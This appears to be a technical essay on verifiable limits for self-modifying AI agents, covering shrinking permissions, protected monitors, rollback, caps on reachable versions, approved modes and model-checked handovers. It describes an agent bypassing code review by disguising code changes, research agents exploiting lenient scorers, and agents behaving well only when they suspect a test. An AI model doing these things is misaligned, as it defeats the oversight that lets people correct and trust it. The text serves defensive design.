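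A ban on written repairs may also lead the owner to retrain the model instead, which can be harder to inspect and undo. In Shao's customer-service cases, the models behaved safely without the misleading history, so deleting it should remove the problem. But after a model had trained itself, additional safety training raised its rate of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the original level. Useful written rules can still contain harmful steps, but an engineer can read and delete them.

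Forbidding every repair would also conflict with the third condition for corrigibility. If an update disconnected the shop's error log, the engineers would want the agent to reconnect it, or at least tell them it had stopped working.

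## Verifiable limits on what an agent may change in itself

An owner who wants an agent to repair itself but cannot inspect every repair needs limits that hold whatever the agent decides to change. Such a limit is only as reliable as the method used to check it, and people use "verification" to mean at least four kinds of check.

### Four kinds of verification

A proof about code covers every possible input. Suppose the harness of the online shop's agent has a file-writing function that should refuse any path outside the agent's own folder. Engineers can test thousands of paths, but a proof shows that the function refuses every path outside that folder. A small program called a proof checker confirms each step of the proof.

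Exhaustive checking uses a simplified model with a finite number of states. For example, a code change might be a draft, under review, approved or live. A program can follow every possible sequence of steps and look for one in which a change goes live without approval. This gets harder as the model grows, because 20 code changes have 4<sup>20</sup> combinations of states, about a trillion.

An integrity check compares what is running now with what someone approved earlier. It usually relies on a hash, a short value computed from a file's contents, which almost certainly changes if even one byte of the file does. If the monitor's hash matches the stored one, the monitor almost certainly hasn't changed since it was approved, but it may have been faulty even then.

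A statistical test runs an agent on a sample of tasks to estimate how often it fails. This measures competence directly, but ruling out rare failures takes hundreds of tasks.

### Rice's theorem and the ways around it

No program can correctly determine, for every proposed version of an agent, whether that version would ever delete its logs. This follows from Rice's theorem, from 1953. If some programs have a certain property of behavior and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

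The log example shows why. Suppose the owner had such a checker. For any program *P*, the owner could write a second program that runs *P* in a closed simulation, where *P* cannot touch the logs, and then deletes the logs. The second program deletes the logs if and only if *P* finishes. The checker could therefore determine whether any given program ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

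The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, gives the example of whether a program's description has at most 100 states, which anyone can check by counting. An owner can similarly check whether a file has changed or a list contains a certain permission. There are also several ways to deal with behavior:

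- Engineers can prove a property of one particular program, since the theorem only excludes a single procedure that works for all of them.
- The gate can reject every change that it cannot prove safe, at the cost of rejecting some harmless ones.
- The owner can restrict the agent to a finite set of settings and check them all, if there is enough time.
- The harness can make the behavior impossible. If the agent has no write access to the logs, nobody has to predict whether it would delete them.

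Gumbau Mezquita draws a much stronger conclusion, that only a system that has stopped changing its behavior can have a lasting guarantee of safety. This may be true of an agent that can turn itself into any program. But a harness can maintain a particular guarantee by allowing only changes that preserve it. Gumbau Mezquita regards such restrictions as a sacrifice of generality, which a shop can probably accept.

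The four limits proposed here use restrictions of this kind. Existing systems enforce parts of them, but nobody seems to have tested all four together.

1. The agent's permissions can shrink, but they cannot grow without outside approval.
2. The monitor, the gate, the logs and the stop control lie outside what the agent can write.
3. The owner can undo every change to the agent's instructions, memory and tools together.
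4. The agent can reach only versions within a range that the owner fixed in advance.

### Permissions that can only shrink

Let *A<sub>t</sub>* be the set of everything that version *t* of the agent is allowed to do. The gate may accept a change without asking anyone only if

*A*<sub>*t*+1</sub> ⊆ *A<sub>t</sub>*

which means that the new version has no permission that the old one lacked. Here are two invented proposals from the shop's agent:

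| Permission | Current version | Proposal A | Proposal B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read orders | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Edit the shop's code | Yes | Yes | No |
| Issue refunds of up to $50 | Yes | No | No |
| Email customers | No | No | Yes |
| Gate's decision | | Accept | Ask the owner |

Proposal B has fewer permissions than the current version, but it fails because one of its permissions is new. Each refund amount counts as a separate permission, so the agent may lower its refund limit to $20 but not raise it to $60.

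The gate only has to compare two lists, so Rice's theorem is no obstacle. The harness must then enforce the list whenever the agent uses a tool. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) recommends checking each tool call instead of relying on a broad permission granted at the start. The paper reviews 89 sources and concludes that enforcement at run time is still one of the main gaps.

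An agent with fixed permissions can still get better at its work. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) demonstrates this with tiny programs that combine true-or-false inputs in a tree. Each junction applies AND, OR or XOR (true if exactly one of two inputs is true). Every junction starts as AND, and a repair program tries to produce a required set of outputs by changing the junctions it may change.

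With eight inputs, the tree has seven junctions. The repair program can produce 3<sup>4</sup> = 81 different programs if it may change only the four junctions next to the inputs, and 3<sup>7</sup> = 2,187 if it may change all seven. Lu compared two ways of searching these programs in 36,864 paired runs across four combinations of tree size and permissions. With eight inputs and full permissions, both solved the same 2,187 tasks, but blind search needed an average of 1,094 checks to find the right program, while a search that learned from each failed check needed about 10.

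No search method can make up for a missing permission. Suppose the required program is (*a* AND *b*) OR (*c* AND *d*), but the final junction is fixed at AND. When *a* and *b* are true and *c* and *d* are false, the output should be true. But the junction of *c* and *d* gives false with any of the three operators, so the final junction also gives false. Lu proves the same for larger trees. The experiment involved no language model, but the proof does not depend on how the repair program chooses its candidates.

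An owner can let an agent improve its methods without letting it expand its permissions. The agent's success rate can rise whether or not its permissions have grown, so the owner has to compare the lists of permissions from before and after the change.

This limit does not stop an agent from using its existing permissions in new ways. When the shop's agent got around code review by submitting bug fixes as text changes, its list of permissions stayed the same. To prevent this, the engineers would have to define the permission by what a change contains, not by the form the agent uses to submit it. Permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous in combination. An agent that can read customer records and send data to any website can leak the records without gaining a new permission.

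### What L3M proves and what it trusts

Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026), in *L3M*, describe a harness built at Amazon that enforces shrinking permissions. They wrote it in Lean, a language for both writing programs and proving theorems about them. It works as follows:

1. A person writes a grant, which lists what the agent may read, change and contact.
2. When the agent starts, the harness creates a token for each permission in the grant. Only one part of the harness's code can create each type of token.
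3. Every operation on files, the network or other programs requires the matching token. Code that tries to use the network without a network token does not compile.
4. If the agent starts a helper agent, the harness refuses any request for permissions that go beyond its own.

The agent can still write new tools. Suppose it often searches the code for unfinished work marked "TODO". It can write a program that does this in one step, but the program must declare that it needs to read files. The harness offers the new tool to the agent only if the agent's existing tokens allow it to read those files, so the agent works faster without gaining any new access.

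Eisenach and colleagues proved several properties of the harness's checks.

| Property | What the proof leaves open |
|---|---|
| A file tool cannot name a path outside the agent's folders | The harness checks links between folders at run time |
| A helper agent starts with no more authority than its parent | A person can later give it more |
| A tool that the agent writes names only permitted building blocks directly | Engineers have to trust the code that loads the tool |
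| The harness can restore the old contents of an edited file | Git, the system that stores them, must return them intact |
| Someone reviews every action that is neither undoable nor limited in advance | This holds under the default review setting |

The proofs also depend on components that nobody has verified within L3M, including Lean's proof checker and compiler, six small C files, the Linux kernel, several helper programs and the model provider's service. The person who writes the grant must also choose well. Eisenach and colleagues argue that the individual checks together make the system secure, but they have not proved it and say explicitly that they have no safety theorem for a whole session.

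The restrictions reduce what an agent can accomplish. On 37 command-line tasks, Claude Opus 5 had a 41.7% success rate within three attempts when L3M gave it a shell, a tool that runs almost any command. The rate was 27.0% when it had only tools that L3M could undo or limit in advance. The difference comes from the choice of tools. Claude Code, with its permission checks turned off, reached 59.5%, though part of its lead may be because Eisenach and colleagues had not yet tuned L3M's instructions or tools.

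### A monitor that the agent cannot edit

The shrinking-permissions rule is worthless if the agent can edit the program that enforces it. Let *W* be everything that the agent can write to, including through its tools and helper agents. Let *K* be the monitor, the gate, the logs and the stop control, together with the standards and settings they rely on. The limit requires that *W* and *K* have nothing in common:

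*W* ∩ *K* = ∅

The logs still have to record what the agent does, so the harness writes the entries itself. L3M does this and stores each agent's grant where the agent cannot write.

Ganesan (2026), in *Infinity Machine*, describes a research agent with a similar division. A protected kernel contains the scoring programs, hidden tests, gate, version history and budget. An editable "genome" contains the instructions, tools, memory and the procedure for proposing improvements. Whenever the agent proposes a change to its genome, the kernel runs these checks:

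- The change affects at most 12 files, all of them in the genome.
- Every file in the kernel is identical, byte for byte, to the approved one.
- Scores on two sets of tasks, one of them held out, fall by no more than 0.03.
- The new version costs at most 1.5 times as much to run.

If a score rises by more than 0.3, the kernel holds the change for a person to review. This is sensible because a very large gain may mean the agent has found a way to cheat. There is little evidence about how well the gate works, though. The system tried only once to adopt a set of lessons it had written for itself, and the gate rejected the attempt because of the cost.

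A byte-level check can miss an alteration that someone makes and reverses between two checks. It also misses changes to files outside the protected area, which the monitor may depend on. In the shop, nobody altered the program that runs the tests, but the payment tests had moved to another folder. The owner should therefore protect the list of required tests as well as the program that runs them.

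The same kind of fingerprint could keep an approval from going out of date. An agent needs credentials, such as a password or digital key, to reach the customer database. The owner could tie them to the agent's current configuration:

1. A program outside the agent computes a hash of each part: the instructions, memory, tools, harness settings and model version.
2. It then hashes the list of these hashes to get one fingerprint for the whole configuration.
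3. The key server issues a key only if this fingerprint matches one that the owner has approved.
4. Each key expires after an hour.

If the shop's agent rewrites a note, it loses access to customer data within the hour and doesn't regain it until the gate approves the new version. The engineers' approval in March therefore could not automatically cover a June version with 40 new notes. L3M already treats build scripts, the instructions for turning code into a working program, in much the same way. When a person approves a script, L3M stores a hash of its exact bytes, and any edit withdraws the approval.

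Tying credentials to memory could be a nuisance because an agent may update its notes after every task. The owner could leave routine task notes out of the fingerprint, but those notes can change the agent's behavior, so it would be safer to require an approved memory only for the most sensitive work. A model's version number is weaker evidence than a hash of its weights, because a fingerprint based on the version number stays the same if the provider switches to a quantized model under the same name.

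### Undoing a change everywhere at once

Before each change, the harness should save the agent's instructions, memory and tools as one snapshot. Restoring the snapshot must return every part to exactly the saved bytes. The gate can check this by applying the change to a copy of the agent, restoring the snapshot, and comparing the copy's fingerprints from before the change and after the restore.

The parts have to be restored together because restoring only one can leave much of a change in place, as in Tallam's experiment, where 68% of it remained.

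L3M saves a copy of a file before every edit, and a proof shows that the copy can be restored. The proof assumes that Git returns what it stored, and the copies last only until Git's periodic cleanup removes them. An owner who may not discover a problem for three months needs to keep the copies for at least that long.

Some records should not be rolled back. If the agent gave up access to customer data in May, restoring a snapshot from April must not return that access, or the agent could use the undo function to regain permissions. The logs should also stay, since engineers will need them to find out what went wrong. L3M only adds to its log, so a rollback creates another entry and deletes nothing.

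A full restoration also discards good changes. If the agent adopted a harmful note in April and the engineers notice in June, restoring the April version removes everything the agent has learned since. The engineers could submit the later notes to the gate again, but any of them may contain the same mistake.

Undoing a change to the agent does not reverse what the agent has already done. The shop can restore the old payment note in seconds, but customers whom the faulty code charged twice will need refunds. No one can recall a sent email or a copied password. The owner should therefore require approval for irreversible actions while a new version is on trial.

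L3M has a second model review risky actions and consults a person only if the two models continue to disagree. When Eisenach and colleagues had it review every shell command, the models continued to disagree on 2.4% of reviewed calls. Reviews increased model calls by about 85% and did not significantly change the success rate. But L3M does not review every irreversible action. For example, it lets an agent send code to an approved destination without review, because a person has already limited where the code can go.

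### A cap on the versions an agent can reach

An agent that can rewrite itself without restriction will eventually find a version that fits its tests by chance. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) proves when this makes it impossible to learn reliably from a limited number of examples.

They measure the flexibility of a family of rules by its VC dimension (named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis), the largest number of examples for which the family can match every possible combination of yes-or-no labels. Suppose the shop's agent flags suspicious orders with rules of the form "flag every order above a certain amount". For a single order, one such rule flags it and another doesn't. But no such rule flags the smaller of two orders without also flagging the larger, so the VC dimension is 1.

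More complicated rules have a higher VC dimension. If the agent flags an order whenever a polynomial of degree *d* in the amount is positive, the VC dimension is *d* + 1. With degree 19, it can match any labels on 20 orders of different amounts, even random ones, so a perfect match is no evidence that the rule will work on the next order. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that raises the degree by one whenever this improves its score. Each increase looks like progress, but the VC dimension can grow without limit unless the degree is capped.

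The main theorem concerns all the rules that the agent could reach by following its own procedure for changing itself. The agent can learn reliably from a limited number of examples, whatever the pattern in the data, if and only if these rules together have a finite VC dimension, a measure of their flexibility. It is not enough for each version of the agent to be simple. A version with one fixed rule has a VC dimension of 0, but if the agent can switch to any other fixed rule, the rules it can reach have an infinite VC dimension.

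Wang and colleagues therefore propose the Two-Gate rule, which accepts a change only if it meets two conditions:

- The new version's measured error is lower than the old one's by at least 2*ε* + *τ*.
- The new version belongs to a family that the owner fixed in advance, with a VC dimension of at most *K*.

Here *τ* is the smallest true improvement the owner will accept. The margin *ε* is large enough that, with high probability, the measured error of every version in the family is within *ε* of its true error. It is roughly proportional to √(*K*/*n*), where *K* is the cap and *n* is the number of test tasks.

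The factor of 2 allows for the worst case, in which the test flatters the new version and is unfair to the old one. If *R* is the true error and *M* the measured error, then

*R*<sub>new</sub> ≤ *M*<sub>new</sub> + *ε* ≤ *M*<sub>old</sub> − *ε* − *τ* ≤ *R*<sub>old</sub> − *τ*

For example, if *ε* is three percentage points and *τ* is one, the new version's measured error must be at least seven points lower than the old version's. A version with a measured error of 20% can be replaced only by one with 13% or less, and the true error then falls by at least one point. Because every accepted change lowers the true error by at least that much, an agent that starts with a true error of 20% can get at most 15 changes through the gate if no version in the family has a true error below 5%.

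If the owner chooses the family and the thresholds before seeing any test results, the owner can use the same test tasks for every change, because the margin holds for the whole family at once. Some other methods need fresh tasks each time.

The number of test tasks the owner needs depends on the size of the family. For a finite list of *N* versions, a standard formula gives ln(2*N*/*δ*)/(2*ε*<sup>2</sup>) tasks to keep every measured error within *ε* of the true one, with a total chance of failure *δ*. The table uses *ε* = 0.03 and *δ* = 0.05.

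| What the agent may change | Number of versions | Test tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 on/off settings | 32 | about 4,000 |
| 20 on/off settings | about a million | about 9,800 |
| A note of 1,000 letters and spaces | 27<sup>1,000</sup> | about 1.8 million |

Free-form notes are what make language-model agents so adaptable, and they are also what makes the cap hard to apply. The proof has further assumptions that an agent at work may not meet:

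- The tasks are independent and come from a source that does not change.
- Each version uses the rule in its family that best fits the training data.
- The agent changes one kind of component at a time, unless the cap covers all combinations.
- The gate itself stays fixed, or any change to it preserves the cap.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the last assumption raises the question of who guards the gate. Keeping the gate where the agent cannot write to it protects it from the agent, but not from the people who maintain it.

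Nobody knows a useful VC dimension for all the behavior a language model could produce from different notes. In practice, the owner could offer a menu of approved tools and instructions, or cap the number and length of the agent's rules. The Infinity Machine's limit of 12 files per change is not such a cap, because a long series of small changes can still add up to any change. Even a valid cap controls only average error on tasks like those in the test, so a small family of versions can still include one that does serious harm in rare cases.

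### Cheaper proofs about harness code

Until recently, proofs about a harness were impractical for most owners. Proving the operating system kernel seL4 correct took experts years, even though it has only about 8,700 lines of code.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a program many generated inputs to try to make it crash. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the project automatically converted these tests into precise statements, and Claude proved that no input of up to 64 MB would cause a failure. The proofs total about 180 million lines. A program with 18,000 processor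 instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed and prepared fixes for them.

The no-crash guarantees described in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) are narrow. They cover 239 test programs running on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and Linux, and a program that never crashes can still give wrong answers. Other researchers are extending such proofs to x86, the type of processor in most servers. Leip's *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026) presents a proof about a complete Linux program for x86. Working with compiled code means that engineers don't have to trust the compiler.

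The methods used on these libraries should also be practical for parts of an agent harness, such as a gate that compares permissions or a function that adds entries to a log. These parts are ordinary code too, and can be much smaller than a typical library. The methods are not practical for the model's billions of weights.

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses a case involving harness code. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 translate the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, into Lean and other formal languages, which led to 16 proposed bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification services, consider this a good way to find bugs but not a proof that the code is correct, because the model may have translated it wrongly. In one set of tests, leading models wrote descriptions of software that were nearly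 always valid in form but matched the real code only about 46% of the time.

A valid proof can also be useless because it proves the wrong statement. In an example from Tolmach and Klaus, a model had to formalize the false claim that if 3<sup>*x*</sup> = 5, then 3<sup>*x*+2</sup> = 51 (it is 45). The model specified that *x* was a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3<sup>*x*</sup> = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the claim became provable. The shop could make a similar mistake if it used a formal model of the harness that omits text changes to prove that no unapproved code goes live.

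An agent that helps write the proofs might change a theorem's statement to make it easier to prove. Eisenach and colleagues note that a change that breaks one of L3M's theorems will not compile unless it also rewrites the theorem. The theorems and their assumptions therefore belong in the protected area with the gate.

### Protection is not competence

The shop's agent could satisfy all four limits in June and still be bad at payment work. Its permissions are the same as in March, nobody has touched its monitor, the engineers can restore any earlier version, and its notes are on the approved list. But one of those notes still names the old test folder. A proof that the agent cannot edit its monitor covers only the harness, and the agent's skill also depends on the model, the notes and the work itself. Only results can show whether it is still competent, and judging them involves the delays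 and uncertainty of any statistical test.

Good intentions are even harder to establish. Nobody can yet define "well-intentioned" precisely enough to prove it of a model's weights, whereas an engineer can define exactly what it means for a file to stay unchanged. Behavioral tests are also weaker evidence of good intentions than of competence, because an agent with bad intentions could behave well whenever it suspected a test. Eisenach and colleagues design L3M on the assumption that an attacker may take full control of the model's choices. The harness limits the damage to what the grant allows, but the shop's agent could still break the checkout within those limits.

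An agent can also defeat a monitor without editing it. The research agents in Ganesan's system could not write to the kernel that scored them, but they exploited lenient scoring programs four times, usually within one round of work. In another run, an agent had written a scoring program that mistakenly rewarded worse results over better ones, and none of the system's checks caught the mistake.

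## Verifiable limits on how an agent may rearrange its work

Suppose the online shop's agent cannot change its own instructions, memory, tools or permissions. It can still drop a refund fix without telling anyone, pass a database migration to an agent that the engineers don't supervise, or stop working in the middle of a holiday sale. Limits on self-modification do not prevent these actions, because they change only the agent's plan.

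Plan changes are easier to check in one respect. An agent can write an enormous number of different notes into its memory, but a task has only a few possible holders, and an owner can restrict an agent to a few levels of independence. A program can therefore try every combination. The four limits proposed here rely on this:

1. Every task has exactly one accountable holder at all times, and an agent that hands over a task remains its holder until the receiver accepts.
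2. The agent moves only between modes of operation that the owner approved in advance.
3. The agent may lower its own autonomy, but only evidence from outside the agent can restore it.
4. The harness records and reports every drop or handover before it takes effect, and the owner caps the number of such changes per period.

Each limit has precedents in engineering, but there seem to be no tests of the combination on language-model agents.

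### One holder for every task

The first limit requires a task record, a list outside the agent's reach that shows whether an agent or the owner holds each task, and which agent if so. The owner agrees in advance to take back any task, so an impaired agent can always return its work.

*StateGate* (2026) uses a similar separation for agents that follow long procedures. The agent writes down what it claims to have done, but a coordinating program keeps the authoritative record, which the agent cannot edit. A validator looks for the actual files and ignores the agent's report.

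A handover would work as follows:

1. The agent proposes a receiver and describes the state of the task.
2. The harness marks the task as offered. The sender is still the holder.
3. The receiver accepts or declines.
4. If the receiver accepts, the harness replaces the old holder with the new one in a single step. Otherwise, the sender keeps the task.

A program can check at any moment that each unfinished task has one holder. The difficult cases involve missing replies. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which a user allows two payments, and agents A and B may each make one. B pays. A sends its payment request, but the reply gets lost. The controller assumes that A has failed and gives A's payment right to B, which pays again. A's original request then goes through, so the agents make three payments instead of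 two. The paper's protocol keeps A's right reserved until there is proof of what happened to A's request.

The shop needs the same rule. If an agent crashes during a refund, the harness can return the task to the owner, but nobody should repeat the refund until the payment provider confirms whether the first one went through. Zhu and Wang also number each assignment. After a reassignment, the tools reject new requests with the old number, so an agent that restarts after a crash cannot resume work that someone else now holds. This does not cancel requests that a tool has already accepted.

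The record cannot show incomplete work, such as the 12 missed tax calculations, so the harness should mark a task as done only after an outside check. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends comparing the final output with the user's original request, because every agent can finish its part while the whole job remains incomplete.

### Modes that the owner approves in advance

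The shop's engineers might approve these five modes:

| Mode | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| 5. Full | Make any change, including payment changes and database migrations |
| 4. Ordinary code | Make any change except those two kinds |
| 3. Small fixes | Correct text and simple bugs |
| 2. Read only | Read the code and report problems |
| 1. Stopped | Nothing; all of its unfinished tasks have new holders |

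Each mode allows only part of what the mode above it allows, so switching to a lower mode can never add a permission. The harness enforces the current mode whenever the agent calls a tool.

The Simplex architecture is a precedent for such a fallback. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) presented it in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* as a way to upgrade factory and defense systems while they run. Such systems often ran the same program on several computers and followed the majority. This made upgrades awkward, because a new program had no effect until most of the computers ran it, and a bug in it would then bring the system down. Simplex instead runs the new, unproven program while keeping a simpler, trusted one ready to take over.

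Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with two sorting programs, a fast one that is too complex to verify and a slow one that has been proven correct. The system lets the fast program rearrange the items in a list but not add, delete or alter any. It then checks that the result is in order, which is much easier than sorting. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the output is always correct even if the fast program is full of bugs.

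A flight computer can check whether a steering command would leave the aircraft in a state from which a simple controller could recover, even though it often can't check whether the command is correct. In Sha's example, the Boeing 777, the normal controller is complex and new to that aircraft, while the secondary controller is based on control laws from the Boeing 747, with over 25 years of use. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary one can handle.

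According to Sha, engineers of such a system must verify that faults in the complex program cannot corrupt the simple one, that the simple one runs in time, and that it works correctly despite the faults they have allowed for. For a payment change, the shop's fallback could be the previous version of the payment code, with an ordinary script to restore it. The agent must not be able to edit that code or the script, and the script must still work when the agent has crashed.

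In automated driving, a system's operational design domain is the set of conditions its maker designed it for, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. If the car can't or shouldn't finish its trip, it should reach a minimal risk condition, which the engineering association SAE International defines in standard J3016 as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash.

Under a 2022 law, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can also approve changes to a medical device in advance by authorizing a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. For devices that use AI, the FDA's guidance asks the manufacturer to describe the planned changes, explain how it will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. An agent's owner could similarly approve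 each mode in advance, along with the conditions for entering it, what happens to the agent's open tasks, and the test for leaving it.

An approved list can lack the mode that a particular fault requires. None of the five modes for the shop's agent excludes only image work, so if the agent loses the ability to read images, it has to give up more work than necessary or continue with a task it can't do. Adding modes helps, but someone has to design and test each one.

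### Stepping down and returning to full service

Five ordered modes allow 5 × 4 = 20 moves from one mode to another. The agent may make any of the ten downward moves by itself, including a jump from full service to a stop, but the ten upward moves require outside evidence. The harness only has to compare two numbers to enforce this.

The owner can lose useful work when an agent steps down, but an impaired agent that wrongly restores its own powers can do much more harm. An agent's own report is weak evidence that it has recovered, because the fault that spoiled its work may also have spoiled its judgment. *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (2026) cites Prakash's finding that sending tasks to the supposedly best agents fails badly when nobody can verify their self-reports.

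The owner could instead test a copy of the agent on 40 fresh payment tasks in a closed environment and restore full service if the copy fails at most six. An agent that still succeeds on only 70% of tasks would have about a 2.4% chance of passing, while one that has recovered to 90% would have about a 90% chance. The owner would have to limit retests, because a degraded agent that could retake the test every day would eventually pass by luck.

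This limit allows the agent to step down but cannot make it do so, so the owner or a monitor outside the agent must also be able to lower the mode. Popa (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* that California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's robotaxis from the state's freeways in November 2026 and called them an imminent hazard to public safety. Waymo then paused freeway rides in every market. Much like a lower mode, the ban removed one part of the service and left the cars on other roads.

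### Reports before changes, and a cap

Before a drop or handover takes effect, the harness adds an entry to the task record and notifies the owner. The entry gives the task, the old and new holders, the reason and the state of the work. The agent can return a task without waiting for a reply. Because the entry is written first, engineers can still find out what the agent was doing if it crashes right afterward. A program can check the order by comparing the times of the entries and the changes.

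If 30 returned tasks sit in a list that nobody opens, the owner is accountable for them but nobody is working on them. The harness should therefore repeat the notice until a person confirms each task, and contact someone else if nobody has done so after a set time.

The cap on handovers is meant to stop agents from passing the same task around repeatedly. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, warn that a task may pass back and forth between barely qualified agents, or that one failure may set off a cascade of reassignments. They suggest waiting periods and rising fees for repeated transfers. A cap is simpler to check, but capping each agent's handovers is not enough. If three agents may each make three handovers a day, a single task could still change hands nine times that day, so the owner should also cap the handovers per task.

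The cap must never prevent an agent from stopping. If the shop's agent has used up its handovers for the day and then finds that it is corrupting data, it should still be able to stop and return everything it holds. An agent could misuse this exception to get rid of unwanted work, but it would then lose its autonomy until it passed an outside test.

### A model small enough to check completely

Suppose three agents, A, B and C, share four tasks. Each task is held by one of the three agents, has been returned to the owner, or is done, so it has five possible states. The four tasks together have 5<sup>4</sup> = 625 possible states. Each agent is in one of five modes, so the three agents together have 5<sup>3</sup> = 125 combinations of modes. The whole system has 625 × 125 = 78,125 states.

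A model checker is a program that follows every permitted move from the initial state and reports whether any state it reaches breaks a requirement. A sensible requirement is that no stopped agent holds an unfinished task. Of the 78,125 states, 24,849 would violate this requirement, and the checker must show that the rules never lead to any of them.

Now suppose an engineer tries to save time by skipping the receiver's acceptance. When an agent stops, its unfinished tasks go automatically to the next agent in the list, from A to B, from B to C and from C to A. The checker would find this sequence:

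| Event | A | B | C | Holder of task 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Full | Full | Full | A |
| B stops | Full | Stopped | Full | A |
| A stops | Stopped | Stopped | Full | B |

Task 1 now has exactly one holder, as the first limit requires, but that holder has stopped. A test that stops only one agent at a time would not reveal the mistake. Under the correct rule, the task goes to another agent only if that agent accepts it while in a suitable mode, and otherwise returns to the owner.

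Handovers take time, so a more realistic model also includes pending offers. Any of the three agents can offer a task to either of the other two, which adds six possible states per task and raises the total from five to 11.

| What the model includes | Number of states |
|---|---|
| The status of four tasks | 5<sup>4</sup> = 625 |
| Also the modes of three agents | 5<sup>4</sup> × 5<sup>3</sup> = 78,125 |
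| Also pending offers | 11<sup>4</sup> × 5<sup>3</sup> = 1,830,125 |
| Also whether each agent believes that it holds each task | 88<sup>4</sup> × 5<sup>3</sup> ≈ 7.5 billion |

The last row matters because the smaller models store only one status for each task, so they cannot represent two agents working on the same task. In these models, a check that each task has exactly one holder always passes and therefore proves nothing. Suppose A offers a task to B, and B accepts, but its reply arrives late. If A treats the silence as a refusal and resumes work, each agent believes it holds the task. The checker can find this fault only if the model includes each agent's belief.

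Zhu and Wang acknowledge the same weakness in one of their models, which gives each unit of budget a single location by design, so they rely on a written proof and a second model to show that no unit can have two owners. The first model was still useful. A complete search of its 16,592 states found no violations, and when they deliberately added a rule that returned the budget after a timeout, the checker found the fault within a few steps.

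The figure of 7.5 billion states is an upper limit, since the rules make many of them unreachable. If the rules treat every task separately, the checker can examine one task at a time, which requires only 88 × 125 = 11,000 states. A shared cap on handovers would rule out this method because handing over one task could then prevent the handover of another.

A complete search covers only the numbers of agents and tasks set in the model, so success with three agents and four tasks does not prove that the rules work with thirty agents. It also does not show that any work gets done, because a system in which every agent stops and returns all of its tasks meets every requirement. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026) describes a way to guarantee that agents never block each other by waiting for messages in the wrong order, but it does not cover model calls that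 never return, which it leaves for future work.

### What model checking found in the Remote Agent

NASA researchers used a model checker on the executive of the Remote Agent, the program that later controlled the Deep Space 1 probe. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes this work, which they did in April and May 1997, two years before the flight.

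The executive ran several tasks at once, and one might need the camera on while another needed it off. Each task therefore had to lock the conditions it depended on in a table. A background program compared the table with the spacecraft's recorded state and interrupted any task whose condition no longer held. The researchers reduced about 3,000 lines of code to a model of 500 lines and checked two requirements:

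- A task releases all of its locks before it ends.
- If a locked condition fails, every task that depends on it ends.

They found five errors. One violated the first requirement, because an interruption that arrived just as a task was releasing a lock could leave the lock in place. Three violated the second requirement, and the fifth only made some code run twice. The programmers said testing would probably not have found these errors.

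One of the errors could make the background program miss a failure:

1. The program checks the table and finds nothing wrong.
2. It sees that no new events have arrived and decides to sleep.
3. Before it falls asleep, a condition fails and sends a signal.
4. The program goes to sleep without noticing the signal.

The researchers suggested combining the check for new events and the start of sleep into one step that nothing can interrupt. But after their analysis ended, a programmer made the same mistake in another part of the executive. During the flight in May 1999, two processes each waited for a signal that only the other could send, and the executive stopped responding. More than 300 hours of testing on the project's main test system had never triggered this fault, because it required very unlikely timing.

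The researchers then spent a weekend trying to find the cause without knowing what the flight team had discovered. One group picked out about 700 suspicious lines of code, partly because they resembled the error from 1997. A second group built a small model of those lines, and the checker found the deadlock. The flight team had written a repair, but the mission team decided not to send it to the spacecraft because it had not been tested enough and they thought the fault was unlikely to recur.

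Building the 1997 model took about 12 person-weeks, and each run of the checker took at most 20 seconds. The researchers had simplified the code by hand and did not prove that the model preserved every error, so a run that found no errors would not have proved that the real code had none. The errors they did find were all in the real code too.

A handover rule can contain the same kind of mistake. The harness might check that B is working, then assign it the task after B has stopped. The model has to allow events between the check and the assignment, and the real harness has to do both in one step. The engineers should also repeat the analysis whenever they change the code that handles tasks, since the 1997 analysis could not cover code written later.

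### When there is no safe place to stop

An agent can safely move to a lower mode only if its work can stop there. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reported that Waymo cars blocked traffic in San Francisco after the 2026 Fourth of July celebrations. According to a company statement in *美国自动驾驶出租车独立日趴窝Waymo回应* (箫雨, 2026), some cars ran out of power while idling in traffic and needed towing, though nobody was hurt. Stopping can reduce a car's risk of crashing and still leave it blocking other traffic.

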